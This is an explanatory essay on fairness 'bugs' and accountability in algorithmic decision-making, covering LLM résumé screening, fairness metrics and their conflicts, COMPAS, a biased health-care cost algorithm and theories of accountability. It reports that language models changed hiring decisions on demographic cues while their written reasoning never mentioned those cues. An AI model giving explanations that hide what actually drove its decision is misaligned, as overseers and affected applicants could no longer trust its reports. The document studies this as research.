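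Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cue changed, and its written reasoning in those cases never mentioned race or gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that two repairs based on rewording the prompt didn't work.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. To find a direction that represents race, for example, they averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages. When the model processes a résumé, their method moves its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 2 and 6, it would set every candidate's value to 4 and leave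 the rest of the activations unchanged. The model then has much less information about race to act on.

This brought the gaps below 2.5% in every test and typically below 1%. It also worked when the cue was a college with mostly Black students rather than a name, although Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using other data. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so they could test it only on four open models. An employer that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to apply it. They also tested only two races and two genders, and their prompts typically lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real screening system would use.

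Even a good repair may not last beyond the next version. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured names associated with white people by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models had a significant gap in that direction, and nine had one in favour of names associated with Black people, of up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap in either direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then came closer to neutral, but they compared finished models and didn't test any particular repair. Whatever the cause, an employer should rerun its tests whenever the model changes and check for gaps in both directions.

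### Whether companies run these tests

The routine only protects applicants if companies follow it, and there is little evidence that they do. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 fairness testing tools from the research literature, allowing two hours for each, about as long as they thought a professional tester would spend. They managed to install and use five. FairTest and Themis were on the original list but not among the five.

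de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people in the middle of 2024 at a large South American software company. The interviewees worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and a sign language translator. They did test for bias, for example by adding people with different skin tones to their data, but mostly with methods they made up as they went along. Data scientists did most of this work, and the company's specialist testers had only a small part in it. Several people measured accuracy and precision, and one warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. Others said that pressure to deliver quickly had stopped them from looking into bias properly.

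Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, say that adoption of the tools is still limited, and offer a chatbot to help testers plan fairness tests. They base the claim about adoption on earlier studies, not a new survey. De Souza Santos co-wrote all three papers, so this is closer to one research group's view than to three independent findings. The interviews covered a single company, and large AI developers may well do more. Still, if an expert needs more than two hours to get a typical tool running, it would be surprising if many ordinary software firms used one.

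### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

In the *New York Times* column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compares two studies he co-authored, one of biased people and one of biased software. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that having a white-sounding name increased callbacks by 50%. The experiment took months, with faxed applications and a set of voicemail numbers, and the average result couldn't show that any particular firm was at fault. The second study examined a health-care algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. He and his colleagues could in effect query the program hundreds of thousands of times to see what it would do with a patient.

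He argues that bias is easier to find and remove in software than in people. Training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. By the time he wrote the column, his team and the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm had each built a prototype that would correct it. He compares the two problems to a camera that doesn't register dark skin and a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people, and says the camera is much easier to fix.

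The evidence since then mostly supports Mullainathan's view that bias is easier to find in software than in people. Karvonen and Marks reran a model with only a demographic cue changed and found that 63 decisions depended on that cue. Nobody can make a manager forget a résumé and judge it again under another name. The record on removing bias is more mixed, since some repairs moved the discrimination to another attribute or failed as soon as the prompt became realistic. But Mullainathan claims only that software is easier to fix than people, and training people to be less biased barely works.

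Mullainathan accepts that his argument depends on somebody being able to inspect the software and wanting to change it. He says that algorithms can reduce discrimination with "proper regulation", which the United States didn't have. He wants companies to store their data and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine it. He also says that better algorithms won't resolve deeper, structural bias.

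A more serious objection is that the easy repair may fix the wrong thing. *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (Logg, 2019) discusses a hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on its own past hiring decisions. Logg compares blaming the algorithm for bias to blaming a mirror for a bruise. In her view, the bias came from the people who had made those decisions, and outrage at the software let them and their managers avoid answering for it. The same could happen in the hiring example if managers had underrated people from B. An engineer could correct for that in the model within weeks, but the same managers would keep writing appraisals and deciding promotions.

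Mullainathan could reply that the managers were biased before anyone built the model, and that the employer has now at least measured their bias. Logg would probably agree, since she wants organisations to use algorithms to find bias in their own decisions. But the employer would then have to address its managers' bias, which is the hard kind of repair that Mullainathan describes, and the engineer who closed the bug report has no authority over the managers.

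## Who sets the standard that a fairness bug departs from

The hiring model has a fairness bug under the developer's limit on the gap in miss rates, but it would pass a requirement of equal precision. That observation is the start of an argument that calling unfairness a bug already involves accountability:

1. A bug is a departure from a specification.
2. Reasonable fairness specifications conflict, so a system usually can't satisfy all of them.
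3. Choosing among them is a value judgement, because no test of the software can show which one is right.
4. So anyone who calls unfairness a bug relies on a choice that somebody made, and that somebody should have to explain and justify.

If the argument works, a developer can't make unfairness a purely technical matter by calling it a bug. The first premise follows from the definition of a bug, and the second has a mathematical proof.

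### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the conflict with a single equation. It involves the false positive rate, which in the hiring example is the share of unqualified people whom the model accepts. If *p* is a group's base rate, then

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − miss rate).

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* are qualified, and the model accepts *pN* × (1 − miss rate) of them. For each qualified person it accepts, it also accepts (1 − precision)/precision unqualified people, or one for every nine at 90% precision. Multiplying the number of qualified people accepted by this ratio gives the number of unqualified people accepted. Dividing that by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of unqualified people in the group, gives the false positive rate, and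 *N* cancels out.

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is also the same, which means the groups have equal base rates. The one exception is a model with 100% precision, which accepts no unqualified people from either group.

In the hiring example, the base rates are 50% and 30%. Suppose the developer finds better data and cuts B's miss rate to 10% without losing precision. The model then accepts 270 of B's 300 qualified applicants and 30 of the 700 unqualified ones. The table compares the improved model with the original and with one of the repairs described earlier, a lower cut-off for B.

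| | Group A | B, original | B, better data | B, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 25% | 10% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 12.1% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 25% | 30% | 35% |

Even with better data, the false positive rate is 4.3% for B and 10% for the other group, and the acceptance rates are 30% and 50%. To equalise the false positive rates, the model would have to accept 70 unqualified people from B instead of 30, and its precision there would fall to 79%. To equalise the acceptance rates, it would have to accept 500 people from B. Only 300 are qualified, so its precision there couldn't exceed 60%. An article by Kusner and Loftus, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describes a looser American rule for employment, under which each group's acceptance rate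 should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The model with better data would fail that rule too, because B's acceptance rate is only 60% of the other group's.

The lower cut-off fixed the bug the engineers had reported. But a developer who required equal precision would say the engineers had introduced one, since precision is now 90% in A and 76% in B.

A mathematical conflict doesn't always force a painful choice, though. With better data, the model accepts qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and an accepted applicant is equally likely to be qualified in either group. Unqualified people in A are still accepted more often than unqualified people in B, but few people would consider that as bad as turning away qualified applicants. The conflict is much more serious when a false positive harms the person who receives it.

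### COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many American states and localities use it to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. It gives scores from 1 to 10 and doesn't take race as an input. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists matched two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, with criminal records. For most of the analysis they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and they treated scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

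In this case the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had a higher-risk score. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score. Precision is the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
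| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, argued in a 37-page critique that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, and that the unequal errors were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. In July 2016 ProPublica replied that this was "true, but not the whole story", and stood by its conclusions.

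Northpointe was largely right about the arithmetic. If the scores had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27% by Chouldechova's equation. That is still far below the 45% for Black defendants, only because white defendants had a lower base rate. A stricter cut-off doesn't remove the gap either. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have such a score.

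Equal error rates would have had a drawback too. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for white defendants as for Black defendants, 51% of white defendants with higher-risk scores would have reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A judge who read higher-risk scores the same way for both groups would have treated white defendants as more dangerous than they were.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied that the original analysis had ignored the difference in base rates. That analysis included a regression that held prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending constant, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. But holding later reoffending constant means comparing people who had the same outcome, as error rates do. Someone who thinks fairness is about what a score predicts could accept the regression and still side with Northpointe.

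The choice between the two standards is therefore a moral one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and shows how much depends on what officials do with a score. If everyone with a higher-risk score served an extra year, Black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who wouldn't have reoffended (the 21-point gap in false positive rates multiplied by 12 months). But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble. A high score may then be a benefit, and the people wrongly rated as low risk have the most reason to complain. The same table could describe either system, so nobody can choose the right measure without knowing what the deployer will do with the scores.

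Philosophers have defended both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle the matter, because it could mean either that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. Hedden takes the second view, because otherwise a score would be stronger evidence about one group than about another. Hu replies that, unless the predictions are perfect, a score that passes this test for Black and white defendants can still fail it for other groups the same people belong to.

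Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they look at the ratio of false positives to misses. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 misses among Black defendants, or about three false positives for every two misses. Among white defendants, it made 349 false positives and 461 misses, or about three for every four. Babic and Johnson King would treat a difference like this as evidence of unfairness, but not proof.

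Both sides also relied on arrests, and an arrest isn't a crime. Kusner and Loftus warn that records of past offences can reflect racial bias in policing, and new arrests could reflect it too. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly reflect that difference in policing. The equation would still hold for arrests, but neither side's figures would show how well COMPAS predicts crime.

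Whether COMPAS has a fairness bug depends on the specification. It passes if precision may differ by at most five points between Black and white defendants, but fails badly if the same limit applies to false positive rates. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, defended it by the standard it met. A county that bought it could have insisted on another standard, but would then have had to defend that choice to judges, defendants and victims.

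### The health-care algorithm

The conflict over COMPAS was about how to compare groups. A specification can also go wrong earlier, in the choice of what to predict. The best-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which Mullainathan co-authored. The study examined a commercial program that helped health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

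The program predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for the extra care, and those in the top 45% were referred to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

The program showed little bias in predicting cost. Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 on average, and white patients with the same score cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But around the score at which patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty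 getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. The program didn't use race, but it learned to give low scores to patients on whom little had been spent.

To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

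If the specification was to predict cost equally well for both groups, this program met it, and a tester could have approved it in good faith. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. The mistake was to treat cost as a stand-in for need among people with unequal access to care. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, since an accurate prediction would still contain the bias.

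The developer's choice to predict cost was understandable. The extra care was meant partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used programs by how well they predicted cost. The researchers say that such bias is especially troubling because it "can arise from reasonable choices", as quoted in Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. They trained new models in the same way, still without race, on other reasonable targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

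The word "bug" fits this case better than it fits COMPAS. The program's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and it was faulty by that standard. Once the researchers had shown the manufacturer the problem, the two sides didn't need to choose between theories of fairness. The manufacturer confirmed the result on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost and health. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

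But agreement about the goal didn't produce a public explanation of the original choice. The study didn't name the program or its developer, so patients who had missed out on extra care couldn't learn from it who had decided to use cost as the measure of need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

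### How far the argument goes

Some failures violate every plausible standard, so people can call them bugs without first choosing one. Suppose the reversed rating column described earlier scrambles the hiring model's scores for B, and the model accepts 150 qualified and 100 unqualified people from that group. Precision is then 60% in B and 90% in A, the miss rate is 50% in B and 10% in A, the false positive rate is about 14% in B and 10% in A, and the acceptance rate is 25% in B and 50% in A. The model fails on all four measures, and correcting the column would help both the employer and the applicants. The face-analysis programs were a similar case, because the companies reduced errors on darker-skinned women and overall errors at the same time.

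Lazar and Stone propose a standard that fits these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. The argument's second premise is too strong if it means that every charge of unfairness depends on a disputed measure, but it holds for cases like COMPAS, where fixing one measure makes another worse. Even under Lazar and Stone's standard, someone has to decide what counts as unreasonable.

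Green and Hu object to treating a conflict between statistics as a conflict within fairness, which they compare to mistaking the map for the territory. They may well be right, but their objection does little to support a purely technical notion of a fairness bug, because a program can only test a requirement that somebody has put into measurable form. If no formula captures fairness, the person who picks one has even more to explain.

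A developer might answer that the choice isn't its to make. Laws can set a standard, and so can the people whom a system affects. Kusner and Loftus suggest a rotating panel of such people, drawn from different fields, to investigate what algorithms do to them. They praise the statistician Kristian Lum for inviting people with experience of bail decisions to speak at research conferences. If a legislature or panel sets the hiring standard at equal miss rates, the developer has a good answer when asked why it didn't use equal precision, and the legislature or panel has to defend the standard. But the developer would probably still have to choose the labels, the test data and the amount of slack, and the health-care case shows how much can depend on the label alone.

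Other bugs also depend on value judgements. An engineer who calls a leaked password a bug assumes that passwords should stay private, but hardly anyone disputes that, so the engineer doesn't have to defend it. Depending on a value judgement is therefore a reason to state the fairness requirement in the bug report and name whoever approved it, not a reason to stop calling unfairness a bug.

The claim that whoever chose the standard must answer for it also needs support, since people make plenty of choices that they don't have to justify to anyone. This choice is different because it helps decide which qualified people lose a job, or which defendants wait for trial in jail, and those people usually had no part in it. A developer may have to answer for the choice without being at fault. For example, it could explain why it chose equal miss rates, and a regulator could find the explanation sound.

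Finally, a developer may never have chosen a fairness requirement. If it trained the hiring model only to be accurate, then on a strict reading of the first premise the model has no fairness bug, however badly it treats group B. That reading would reward developers for writing down fewer requirements. To avoid this, the specification has to include requirements from someone other than the developer.

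### Manganini on users and designers

Manganini defends a theory of this kind, which she takes from Buda and Primiero. In this theory, designers, coders, owners, policy makers and end users all have requirements for a program, and the specification is the largest consistent set of these requirements. It can change as people find new uses for the software. The usual view is instead that the designer's intentions determine what a program should do, and that everything below them, from the code to the hardware, is correct if it carries them out.

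Manganini illustrates the difference with two events from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi started making pictures with the drawing tools in Excel, a spreadsheet program. Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which stole passwords and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. The software's designers had foreseen neither use, so a theory based only on their intentions puts both in the same category. But later versions of the software included better drawing tools and, by default, blocked downloaded macros, the small programs that such viruses use. The specification came to permit the first use and forbid the second, and Manganini counts only the second as an error.

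Designers of a learned model can only encourage or discourage a behaviour through training, so Manganini distinguishes a system that falls short of the designer's intentions from one that contradicts the user's instructions. Both can happen at once. When she and her co-authors asked Microsoft's image generator for "a person holding a knife", it produced cartoon characters holding wooden spoons, all male except for a tomato. They attribute this to an automatic filter against violent or racially biased pictures. If they are right, a filter meant to meet one requirement caused the system to break the user's instruction and produce an unbalanced mix of genders.

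This theory describes the COMPAS dispute well. Northpointe, the judges and the counties all had a claim to say what the program should do, and Northpointe's standard didn't automatically take precedence. The theory helps less in deciding the dispute. If correctness depends on people's requirements converging, and they don't converge, it isn't clear whether the program was wrong.

Another problem with the theory is that Manganini's list of those who set requirements doesn't mention the people a system judges, such as job applicants and defendants, who don't use the software in any ordinary sense. She leaves the list open, so they could be added, or a policy maker could speak for them. She also counts a behaviour as an error only if the specification explicitly forbids it, so a gap that nobody has yet noticed and prohibited wouldn't be an error. A critic like ProPublica, which thought it was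 reporting a breach of an existing requirement, would then be asking for a new one.

### Her objections to treating unfairness as a design error

Manganini accepts that biased data cause unfair predictions and that developers should look for better data. But she has three objections to describing unfairness only as the result of a bad design choice, avoidable through better design.

One is that people who only want to eliminate errors may fail to learn from them. Her example is an image classifier that labels a panda a gibbon after tiny changes to the picture. Most researchers regard this as a glitch to remove. Others think the classifier has picked up real patterns that people can't see, and the philosopher Buckner compares such cases to the Doppler effect, which makes the pitch of a passing train's horn seem to change. Listeners could dismiss the change as an illusion, but scientists who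 understood it used it to measure speed. The health-care algorithm is a better example for her purposes. Its error revealed that hospitals were spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, and a developer who quietly changed the target would have fixed the scores without disclosing that gap. Still, a good bug report also records causes, so her objection applies more to hasty debugging than to debugging in general.

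Another reason is that models change over time. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant to pay off some debt and apply again. She takes three years to do this, but by then the bank has retrained the model, and the new version refuses her too. Each version might pass a fairness test on the day of its release, and the bank would still have misled her. Manganini concludes that fairness needs continuing maintenance and can't be something designers build in once. Engineers could meet part of this objection by retesting each new version, but they would also need a requirement that covers promises made under the old one, which a test of a single version can't check.

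Her last reason is that she thinks the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is an illusion. If the data are free of bias, she argues, the most accurate model is also the fairest, because it is the most faithful to reality. If the data are biased, the test data are biased in the same way, so the measured accuracy that developers are afraid of losing isn't worth keeping.

The first half of Manganini's claim is hard to accept, because it holds only if fairness means matching the world as it is, which is one of the contested specifications. Even with accurate data, precision and error rates conflict when base rates differ. In the hiring example, everyone trusts the assessor's results, yet the lower cut-off for B raised the number of mistakes from 200 to 221.

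The second half is much stronger, and the health-care study supports it. The patients the cost model ranked in the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the model that predicted chronic conditions. A developer who measured accuracy in dollars would see a real loss in switching to the second model. But the models were about equally good at finding the sickest patients, so a program meant to find sick people would lose hardly any accuracy by switching.

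## What accountability is, and what hides it

When a system breaks a fairness requirement, or meets a badly chosen one, the people who chose the requirement, built the system and used it may all owe an explanation. Calling them accountable can mean that they are to blame for a harm, that others can make demands of them, or that an institution can question them and judge what they did. Writers on machine learning take these ideas mainly from the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Gary Watson and the political scientist Mark Bovens.

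### Blame, demands and forums

Nissenbaum's criticism of the word "bug" starts from Feinberg's analysis of blame, in which someone is to blame for a harm only if they caused it through a faulty act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is faulty if it made harm inappropriately likely, either on purpose or through negligence, and the harm must be of the kind that the act made likely. Suppose the developer of the hiring model released it without comparing the groups' miss rates, and also stored applicants' files without a password. Both acts were careless, but leaving files unprotected makes theft likely, not unequal rejections. The developer is at fault for the unequal rejections because it skipped the comparison.

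As Cooper and colleagues explain Nissenbaum's view, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She also saw that software splits Feinberg's conditions between different people. The designer makes the faulty choice, but the user usually takes the action that leads directly to the harm. In the hiring example, an engineer at the software company may have picked the labels, while a recruiter who had never heard of them sent the rejection letters.

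Feinberg's conditions concern a person and what they did, while Watson also considers the people who respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes his distinction between attributing an act to someone and holding them accountable for it. An act is attributable to a person if it comes from their own values and so reveals what they care about. Holding them accountable means demanding certain conduct of them and responding adversely if they fall short, which raises the further question of whether this is fair to them. Watson thinks it may be right to moderate our blame of someone whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult to respect the standards we apply, even though the act is still attributable to them.

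Imagine an engineer who cares only about accuracy and decides not to test for differences between groups. The decision reflects her priorities, so it is attributable to her. But if her company never taught her about discrimination and punished anyone who delayed a release, it might be unfair to penalise her. Attributionist philosophers disagree. They think that if an act is attributable to someone in the right way, others may hold that person accountable for it. On either view, accountability requires somebody to make a demand of the person responsible. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that responsibility is a "triadic relationship", in which someone is responsible to others for something.

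Bovens studied the European Union, whose critics complained that its institutions answered to nobody. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability in terms an observer can check, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences don't have to be formal punishments. Ombudsmen in many countries can't impose sanctions but are still good at securing redress, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be a penalty in itself.

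The people to blame for a harm are not always the people accountable for it in Bovens's sense. A director may have to answer for a release she knew nothing about, and a careless programmer may never face a forum. Cooper and colleagues argue that people who are to blame for a harm almost always belong among those who must answer for it, and that people harmed through blameworthy conduct almost always belong in the forum. Journalists, regulators and groups that represent the victims can belong there too.

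### Publishing figures and paying damages

Suppose the software company publishes the two groups' miss rates on its website. It has been transparent, but nobody in particular has to examine the figures, and the company doesn't have to reply to anyone who does. So Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability, not a form of it. He also distinguishes accountability from consultation, in which people give their views before a decision. A panel of applicants that advised on the model's design would become a forum only if it could later ask the company why it had ignored the advice, and if the company might face consequences for a bad answer. Still, expecting to be questioned can change what people do beforehand, since they may prepare for the questions.

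Liability is about who has to pay. In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), Hannah Arendt agrees with Feinberg that people can be liable for things they haven't done but can't be guilty of them. An insurer could compensate all 75 qualified people in group B whom the model rejected, without anyone explaining how the developer came to release it. A regulator could also question the developer for months and publish a damning report without the applicants ever receiving any money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nissenbaum advised keeping liability separate from accountability. Liability concentrates on punishment and compensating the victim, while accountability means assessing the actions of everyone involved.

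A forum also needs a standard to judge by, and accountability can't supply one. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) argues that accountability's main function is to check whether people comply with principles settled elsewhere. A forum that hasn't decided between equal precision and equal miss rates can ask the developer why it chose one, but can't yet judge whether the choice was correct. Lechterman thinks such questioning can still expose egregious wrongdoing, which people can recognise without agreeing on every principle, and that the answers can help regulators work out a standard.

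Some disputes about accountability arise because people have different forums in mind. Lechterman cites a finding by Grant and Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. A software company could be in the same position if it sent the employer monthly reports, answered all the employer's questions and knew that a bad answer could lose it the contract, while the rejected applicants had no way to ask it anything.

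### Who answers to whom in the hiring example

Cooper and colleagues ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and the answers differ for each company involved. The question about circumstances covers what the accountable party (the actor) owes those it answers to (the forum), such as an explanation or answers to their challenges.

Hiring systems often involve a third company besides the developer and the employer. Suppose a supplier trained a language model on a vast amount of general text and released it for many purposes, and the developer then trained it further on hiring records. The table gives one reasonable set of answers. It describes what the companies arguably ought to do and doesn't summarize any country's law.

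| Who | For what | To whom | Under which circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the pre-trained model | What it disclosed about the training data, known biases and unsuitable uses | Developers who build on the model; regulators | When a developer reports a problem or a regulator investigates, it explains which tests it ran and what they found |
| Developer of the hiring model | The choice of labels, the testing, and the release of a model with a 15-point gap | The employer; regulators; applicants' representatives | Before a sale, it discloses miss rates by group; after a complaint, it justifies its choices |
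| Employer (the deployer) | The decision to use the model, the rejections, and any failure to monitor them | Applicants; courts; regulators | When an applicant asks, it gives reasons and names someone who can review the decision |

The rows depend on each other. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that many organisations that deploy AI need information from further up the supply chain to meet their legal duties, and a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. If the developer won't tell the employer which labels it used, the employer can't explain the rejections, even if it wants to.

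Cooper and colleagues raise a problem that isn't visible in the "to whom" column. All 300 qualified people in B faced a higher risk of rejection, but the model rejected only 75 of them. It isn't obvious whether the developer owes an account to the 300 or to the 75. At A's miss rate the model would have accepted 45 of the 75, so on average each of them has a 60% chance of having been rejected because of the gap. But the 75 can't demonstrate the gap from their own cases, since even a fair model would reject some qualified people. A body representing the whole group could question the developer about the pattern, and each rejected applicant could question the employer about her own case.

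The forums may also disagree, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether the rejections were lawful, and an engineering association would ask whether the testing met professional standards, so a developer could satisfy one and fail the other.

### Many hands

Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer failures: calling the failures bugs, dividing responsibility among many people ("many hands"), blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has made all four worse.

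"Many hands" is the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. Even in older software, several teams write separate modules, the modules rely on other companies' programs, and the hardware can fail. Machine learning involves more people. One group may define the task and collect the data, another may train dozens of versions and keep whichever scores best, and a third may monitor the model in use. If the model is built on a pre-trained one, everyone who worked on that earlier model also contributed.

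In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to identify the organisations in the AI industry and how they are connected. They began with 36 large model providers, searched for public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 of them. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after filtering out those that rarely appeared. Any one hiring system presumably involves only a tiny fraction of these, and some of the links are between competitors or investors. But the map also omits private deals, so a rejected applicant couldn't rely on it to find every company involved in the decision.

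Many hands can hide the size of a problem as well as who caused it. Suppose applicants must pass three companies' components in turn, and each component wrongly rejects 3.5% of the qualified people from A who reach it and 9% of those from B. Together, the three components wrongly reject about 10% of the qualified people from A and 25% of those from B. Each company can truthfully report a gap of 5.5 points, and none of them alone caused the final gap of about 15 points. Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage, not just the finished system. In this case, auditors would need a stricter limit for each stage than for the whole system. To keep the final gap within two points, they would have to limit each component's gap to about 0.7 points.

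Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands in a large organisation. It can hold the organisation itself to account, without having to work out who did what. It can call the person at the top, who then questions the people below. It can hold every member responsible, which is quick but usually unjust, because a junior statistician would answer for the director's fraud. Or it can judge individuals by what each of them contributed, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. He considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but the forum must then establish what each person did.

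The applicants would probably do best to start with an organisation, since they don't know any of the engineers' names. But Bovens was writing about single organisations, and the hiring example has three companies with no one in authority over all of them. Someone, perhaps a legislature, would have to decide which company answers first. The employer is an obvious candidate because the applicants know who it is. It could then demand an account from the developer, and the developer from the supplier.

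We can hold a company to account without finding a guilty employee. Feinberg allowed for the "collective but nondistributive fault of the group itself", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*. If every engineer did her assigned task well but the company never assigned anyone to compare the groups, the fault would be the company's, even if no engineer shared it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ladd argued that one person's being responsible doesn't mean that others aren't, while Gotterbarn noticed that people tend to treat each party as less responsible once they have identified several.

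### Blaming the computer

An applicant who asks why the employer rejected her may hear that "the system" did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why this sounds plausible. The computer is often the immediate cause of the harm, and it does a job that a responsible person used to do. People also tend to attribute intentions to computers, especially those designed to converse like humans. And anyone who thinks one culprit is enough will stop looking once they have blamed the machine.

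Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death, but it doesn't intend anything. Blaming the computer also makes it hard for the applicant to contest a decision, because she can't challenge a computer directly and may not know whom to petition instead (Blog of the APA, 2023).

According to Lechterman's summary, Floridi and Sanders instead think an AI system can't be responsible for wrongdoing but can be accountable for it, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This doesn't fit Bovens's definition very well. Deleting the hiring model would stop it from rejecting anyone else, but nobody would have justified the rejections. A language model can generate a justification on request, but Karvonen and Marks found that it may leave out the cue that changed the decision. Somebody at the company would still have to check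 and vouch for the explanation.

People can also use mathematics as a scapegoat. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Northpointe, which blamed COMPAS's unequal errors on the conflict between fairness measures.

A developer could also blame chance for an unfair model. Training programs usually shuffle the records, and Cooper and colleagues mention research by Forde and others in which changing the order alone made a tumour-detection model's performance surprisingly variable. Suppose the developer trains the hiring model five times with different shuffles, and the gaps in miss rates are 4, 7, 9, 12 and 15 points. Chance explains why the gaps differ, but not why the developer released the version with the 15-point gap or, if it trained the model only once, why it didn't try again.

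### Ownership without liability

Nissenbaum noticed that software companies were strengthening their property rights while avoiding liability for harm, partly through licences that buyers accepted by opening the package or, later, by clicking a button. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues found that both trends had continued. Vendors called their systems trade secrets and refused to let independent auditors examine them. Manufacturers blamed users for accidents, as Tesla did with its Autopilot driving feature. Companies also claimed ownership of the data passing through their servers, but no clear rules covered their liability if someone stole it.

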